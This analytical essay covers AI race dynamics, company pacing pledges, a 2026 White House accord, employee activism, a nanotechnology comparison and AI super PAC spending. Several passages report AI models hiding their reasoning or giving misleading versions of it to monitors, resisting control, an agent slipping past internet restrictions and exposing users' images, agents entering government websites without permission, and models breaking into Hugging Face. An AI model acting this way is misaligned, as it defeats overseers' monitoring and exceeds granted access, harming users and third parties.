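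Smaller cuts in safety make the problem worse. With enmity *e* at 0.1, a company that lowers its safety level from 0.9 to 0.89 still wins for certain, and its expected payoff rises from 0.855 to 0.89. Its rival then has a reason to drop to 0.88, and so on. If the companies are equally capable and know it, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a safety level of zero for any enmity above zero.

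A team with a lead can be more careful. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level, *s*, is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* measures how much the teams dread each other's success. A leader that is 0.1 ahead will set *s* at only 0.2 if *e* is 0.5, but will take full precautions if *e* is 0.1. This gives some support to Anthropic's wish to stay in front, because a company that is level with a careless rival can beat it only by being even more careless. But a lead provides much less safety when *e* is high.

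Enmity in this sense can have unselfish motives. OpenAI's founders feared that one person might use AI to become a dictator, and Amodei fears what authoritarian states would do with it. The more people fear such outcomes, the more risk they may accept to win. The July letter could help by showing employees that their rivals share their concern. Schulman wrote that he signed partly because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

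It is less clear whether companies should tell each other how capable their models are. When OpenAI published its models' perplexity in November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, *e* at 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

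- zero if nobody knows anything;
- 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability;
- 42 per cent if every team knows both.

AI companies already know a lot about their own models, so publishing more might reduce the danger in this case. But if *e* is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster rises from 33 to 42 per cent when the teams learn about each other. Friendly companies therefore have more to gain from openness than hostile ones.

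All these numbers depend on strong simplifications. In the model, the race happens once, the first powerful AI settles everything, and nobody can learn from a minor accident. Each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, although some real precautions also improve the product. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could include uncertain capabilities, different levels of enmity and gradual decisions. They also suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose alone, but they don't include such agreements in their calculations.

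The model also treats each company as a single decision-maker, so it cannot represent disagreement between researchers and executives. OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training without waiting for the other. In the model, evenly matched teams would not do this if they minded losing at all. The calculations explain why shared concern may not slow anyone, but they cannot predict how much a particular company will slow down.

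### How company heads and the White House replied

The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters in Washington that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". The Trump administration was already holding back some models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. But a delayed release does not necessarily slow research, because a company can still use the model internally to help build the next one.

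In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned and Amodei called for the industry to slow down, other company heads supported the call, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary safety standards, with or without government help. It also said it would advocate a compatible international approach to deciding when development should slow or stop.

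Governments were less united. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes mixed reactions from policymakers around the world, and President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "hoax". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". China's response was a particular problem for the July signatories, who had asked for an international effort. The Chinese government has little reason to join if it believes that pacing is a way to keep American companies ahead.

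At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting, and that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord created no legal obligations as signed.

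The accord gave the July signatories only part of what they wanted. Audits can show whether a company takes the precautions it has promised, and any system of pacing would need such checks. But audits do not limit how fast AI advances, and an accord between American companies and the US government does not bind developers in other countries. The accord did lead to some action, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as a way of fulfilling the accord.

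### What employees could change

Shahar Avin had expected researchers to have bargaining power because they are scarce, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, found signs of this at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

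An OpenAI spokesperson instead said that the company based its policies on what it saw in its own technology. Other sources told Curi that AI companies now saw some regulation as inevitable and were trying to make it as favourable as possible. These motives can coexist, so the bills alone do not show how much the researchers achieved. The cancelled donation is better evidence of their influence, because they had objected to that political group in particular.

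On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. A company has good reason to protect details that could help an attacker, but colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did may become more cautious about raising their own concerns.

By November, some employees wanted much more than the letter had requested. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the newest models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers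 could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with Samuel Marks's impression, two months earlier, that the most senior people were the most worried. Executives may be worried but put more weight on the danger of falling behind, which can look like indifference to a researcher who wants to stop.

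The interviews cannot show how common these views are, because the sources were anonymous and Mills does not say how she chose them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) and *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (NV) emphasise the split between staff and leaders, but both rely on the same interviews. Mills also describes researchers disagreeing among themselves.

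OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so harmed its own interests. Some people inside and outside the companies had discussed keeping the most capable models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was never meant for release.

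The work was also wearing people out. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could take more than 90 hours a week for weeks, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs*. *Are We Making a Monster?* (Lee, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation, describes anxiety and burnout among people who study AI's dangers. Several employees of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had taken leave because of mental strain.

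These are individual accounts, and neither gives a rate of burnout to compare with that of other demanding jobs. Still, burnout could weaken a safety culture. Exhausted people are more likely to miss a warning sign, and if the most worried people leave first, average concern falls among those who remain.

### Promises and changed conduct

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as they became more confident about safety. According to Phoenix New Media's *After Anthropic, OpenAI Also Calls for Putting the Brakes on AI* (2026), a Chinese news story based on TechCrunch's reporting, they did not explain who would enforce the limit or mention a role for governments. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, and that this had hurt its competitive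 position.

The September pause followed several security incidents. In one, an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. In others, agents got into government websites without permission. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also paused part of its training in August, when it moved resources towards safety.

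By early December, the companies had acted on some of their proposals:

| Subject | Promised or proposed | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of training | A common limit that rises as safety improves | OpenAI paused some training in August and September; Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks |
| Measuring progress | Shared limits based partly on perplexity | OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures |
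| Outside checks | Independent audits under the White House accord | Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's; OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors |

The pauses are the strongest evidence of changed conduct, because each company gave up time while its competitors could continue. But the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. They also do not show that the July letter changed anything, since OpenAI had its own security incidents and Anthropic's leaders had favoured some form of pacing before the letter.

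Pachocki's proposal for shared limits would go further. Each company would promise not to let its models pass a given level until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Shaya Zarkesh had feared that Anthropic would always find a reasonable objection to such a plan. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He did raise objections, but he also offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic figures of a kind that companies rarely share.

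Perplexity measures only what a model learns in pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error at tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable. Pachocki accepts that the measure is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the tests use its private code.

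The figures published so far show AI speeding up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined results for 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at prediction, dropped by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A pause of a few weeks would hardly show in that trend, which also includes several months before the letter.

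## People who promote a technology, in nanotechnology and in AI

Developers can slow their own work, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did, but they don't decide alone how fast a technology advances. Writers draw attention to it, investors fund it, and lobbyists and politicians fight over the rules. Molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things molecule by molecule, is a useful comparison for AI because its chief promoter also gave the best-known warning about it.

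### Drexler's promise and warning

The American engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), described "assemblers", machines that would put molecules where a designer wanted them, much as living cells build proteins. Assemblers that could copy themselves would soon be numerous enough for large-scale production. Drexler expected them to bring cheap goods, spacecraft and devices that repair human cells.

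He also warned that a tough self-copying machine able to feed on almost anything could turn living things into copies of itself, a disaster that became known as "grey goo". He still opposed a ban on research because he thought it would restrain only those who obeyed it. He wanted careful democracies to stay ahead and use their lead to build defences. Sam Altman reasoned similarly about Google in 2015, and Dario Amodei still does about authoritarian states.

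Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology. In February 1999 researchers met in Monterey, California, to outline safeguards that would also support active development, according to Jacobstein, in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*. The guidelines that followed in 2000 included these rules:

- No artificial machine should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
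- Devices should depend on something nature does not supply, such as an artificial fuel or a broadcast signal.
- Designers should encrypt a device's instructions so that any copying error makes them useless, which would prevent the device from evolving.
- Self-copying systems should leave records that people can trace.
- Developers should, where possible, share the means of molecular manufacturing only with people who accept the guidelines. Insurers could charge those developers less.

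The dependence on an artificial fuel resembles the use of weakened bacteria after Asilomar, and the insurance discount resembles the one American nuclear plants get for good INPO ratings. The Foresight Institute cited the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA as a model of self-regulation. It wanted developers to adopt their own controls before outsiders imposed "poorly informed" ones. A later version turned the guidelines into scorecards for self-assessment. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, wrote that accepting responsibility for the risks was "not optional", but nobody could enforce this.

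It is hard to find anyone whose conduct the Foresight Institute's guidelines changed. Jim Von Ehr, head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, welcomed them at their launch, but nobody could build a self-copying assembler, so complying didn't require anyone to give up an experiment. By contrast, the biologists of 1974 were already joining DNA, and the NIH could withhold their grants. The Foresight Institute had its norms in place before anyone had a strong incentive to break them, as Joshua Greene later recommended for AI. But an early norm may attract support only because nobody has to give anything up to follow it yet.

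### Why chemists resented the warnings

Chemists were best placed to build Drexler's machines, but many thought the machines were impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that cells already contain molecular machines that build complex structures. Smalley answered that those machines work in water, which limits what they can make.

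Drexler and Smalley's published exchange in 2003 ended bitterly, with Smalley telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Smalley had campaigned for public funding of nanotechnology, and frightening stories put that support at risk. According to University of Toronto Magazine, grey goo was taken up by science-fiction writers, including Michael Crichton, whose 2002 novel *Prey* features swarms of murderous tiny robots. In December 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. An earlier version of the law had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final version called for a study of molecular self-assembly, a less contentious branch of chemistry. Fear of bad publicity could explain that change, but so could honest doubts about Drexler's machines.

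By 2004 Drexler was trying to calm the fears he had helped to create. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports his argument that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines, although runaway machines were still physically possible.

Drexler's warning depended on his most disputed technical claim, so chemists who rejected the claim could ignore the warning too. AI researchers could once dismiss superintelligence in the same way, but this has become harder as AI systems have grown more capable. Drexler was also an outsider to chemistry, as Eliezer Yudkowsky was to AI research.

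### The case for going faster

Some of AI's most prominent promoters make the promise without Drexler's warning. Known as accelerationists, they want AI to advance as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote their best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. He claimed that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also listed "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the labels of a long campaign against technology, and so attacked much of what other industries call safety culture.

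About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 30 million avoidable deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Counting only people alive now, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

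That is less than a tenth of the 5 per cent risk the median AI researcher gave in 2023. But the superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and if the risk is that low, even a delay that removed all of it would barely be worth it. Counting future generations makes the case for delay far stronger. So does doubting that AI would soon halve the death rate, since hospitals may take years to use what AI companies invent. The disagreement is mostly about how large the risk is and how much of it a year of safety research would remove.

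Accelerationists also fear central control. To stop AI everywhere, somebody would have to monitor all computer chips and laboratories, and might keep that power after the danger had passed. Strict rules might also leave the technology to a few large companies that can afford to comply. Many AI safety leaders share the fear that someone will use AI to seize power. But an unregulated race could give the winner the same power.

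Their third argument is that rivals will not stop, so restraint in America would give China the lead. This assumes that the winner could control what it built. In another 2023 essay, Andreessen dismissed the danger of losing control, arguing that AI is not alive and has no goals. But OpenAI's models, which are not alive, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Both sides took the argument into American elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. A rival network, Public First, followed within months. The table draws on Stan's article, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and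 *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

| Network | Aim | Main backers | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with one national law that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won a House race in Florida and mostly safe seats |
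| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's non-profit | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Making support from the AI industry a liability for candidates | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow its gift to be spent on elections. That restriction may matter little, because a group can use the gift for its other work and spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns. Bloomberg's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reports that a former aide to President Trump also announced a $100 million campaign for the administration's AI agenda.

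The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. An observer told Fortune (2026) that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians, in this case that writing AI rules may bring well-funded opposition. Bores lost, but the signal was unclear because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, had been the favourite, and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

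The networks then became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto companies' super PACs do the same because it rewards friendly politicians and produces an impressive win rate.

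The industry's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

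By Gage's figures, accelerationists, who support light regulation, spent $27.9 million through super PACs and their opponents spent $44.4 million, although the accelerationists had more money at the start. Sataua uses another count, which gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than who paid for the advertisements, so the results should not be read as a vote for AI safety. Democrats won control of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates from both parties with the same aim, but it did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

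Local votes on data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers, are better evidence of hostility to the industry, because voters were not choosing between parties' candidates. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 measures. But a person can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or water use without having thought about superintelligence.

### President Trump and the "hoax"

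President Trump's position also changed during the campaign, though not steadily. Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) reports that on 13 September he warned against slowing AI but was open to some guardrails, or safety limits. The next day he called himself the "Hoax Buster" on his social network and wrote that the hoax was the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", as quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) adds that he presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy".

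Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. After the November elections he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", and seemed willing to work on them with Democrats. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he would accept rules only if they did not leave America far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. In fact, China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023, though largely to control their content.

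On 19 November he told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets disagree about what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the word "globalist". Opposing robust regulation would rule out strict American laws, whereas opposing globalist regulation might rule out only international ones. Either position is a setback for the employees who signed the July appeal, because they wanted an international effort.

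Trump never withdrew his claim that the fear of extinction is a hoax. He may have changed his policy a little without changing that belief, since guardrails can also address fraud or hacking. The timing suggests that the election had some influence, but seven weeks before it he had already said he was open to guardrails.

### Why advocates are harder to reach

Most of the intrinsic measures on Seth Baum's list work through a professional community. A researcher who ignores safety may lose the respect of colleagues, but an investor's colleagues may admire boldness. People who build neural networks take a warning from Geoffrey Hinton seriously, but a politician may see him as one expert among many. Stigma from AI safety researchers might even improve an accelerationist's reputation among supporters.

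Advocates also learn about failures second-hand. OpenAI's engineers could study in detail how their models escaped from a test, while a senator or investor mostly sees whatever summary somebody decided to publish. Advocates may also gain from faster development. An investor can lose at most the money invested but can make many times that amount if the company grows, while everyone else shares the harm from a catastrophe.

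Distance can't be the whole explanation, because Brockman helps run a frontier AI company and still became one of Leading the Future's biggest donors. He was also easier to influence than Andreessen because he depends on researchers who could leave, and he dropped a planned further donation after some of them criticised the group. Politicians depend on voters, which gives campaigners a way to influence politicians without first changing their beliefs about superintelligence.

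A few promoters have taken up safety without such pressure. Drexler later studied AI safety at Oxford. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay in November 2023. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but took the risk of extinction seriously, and he wanted to speed up technologies that mainly help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software. In 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. But such a pause would probably cost Buterin much less than it would cost an investor in AI companies, because he made his fortune in cryptocurrency.
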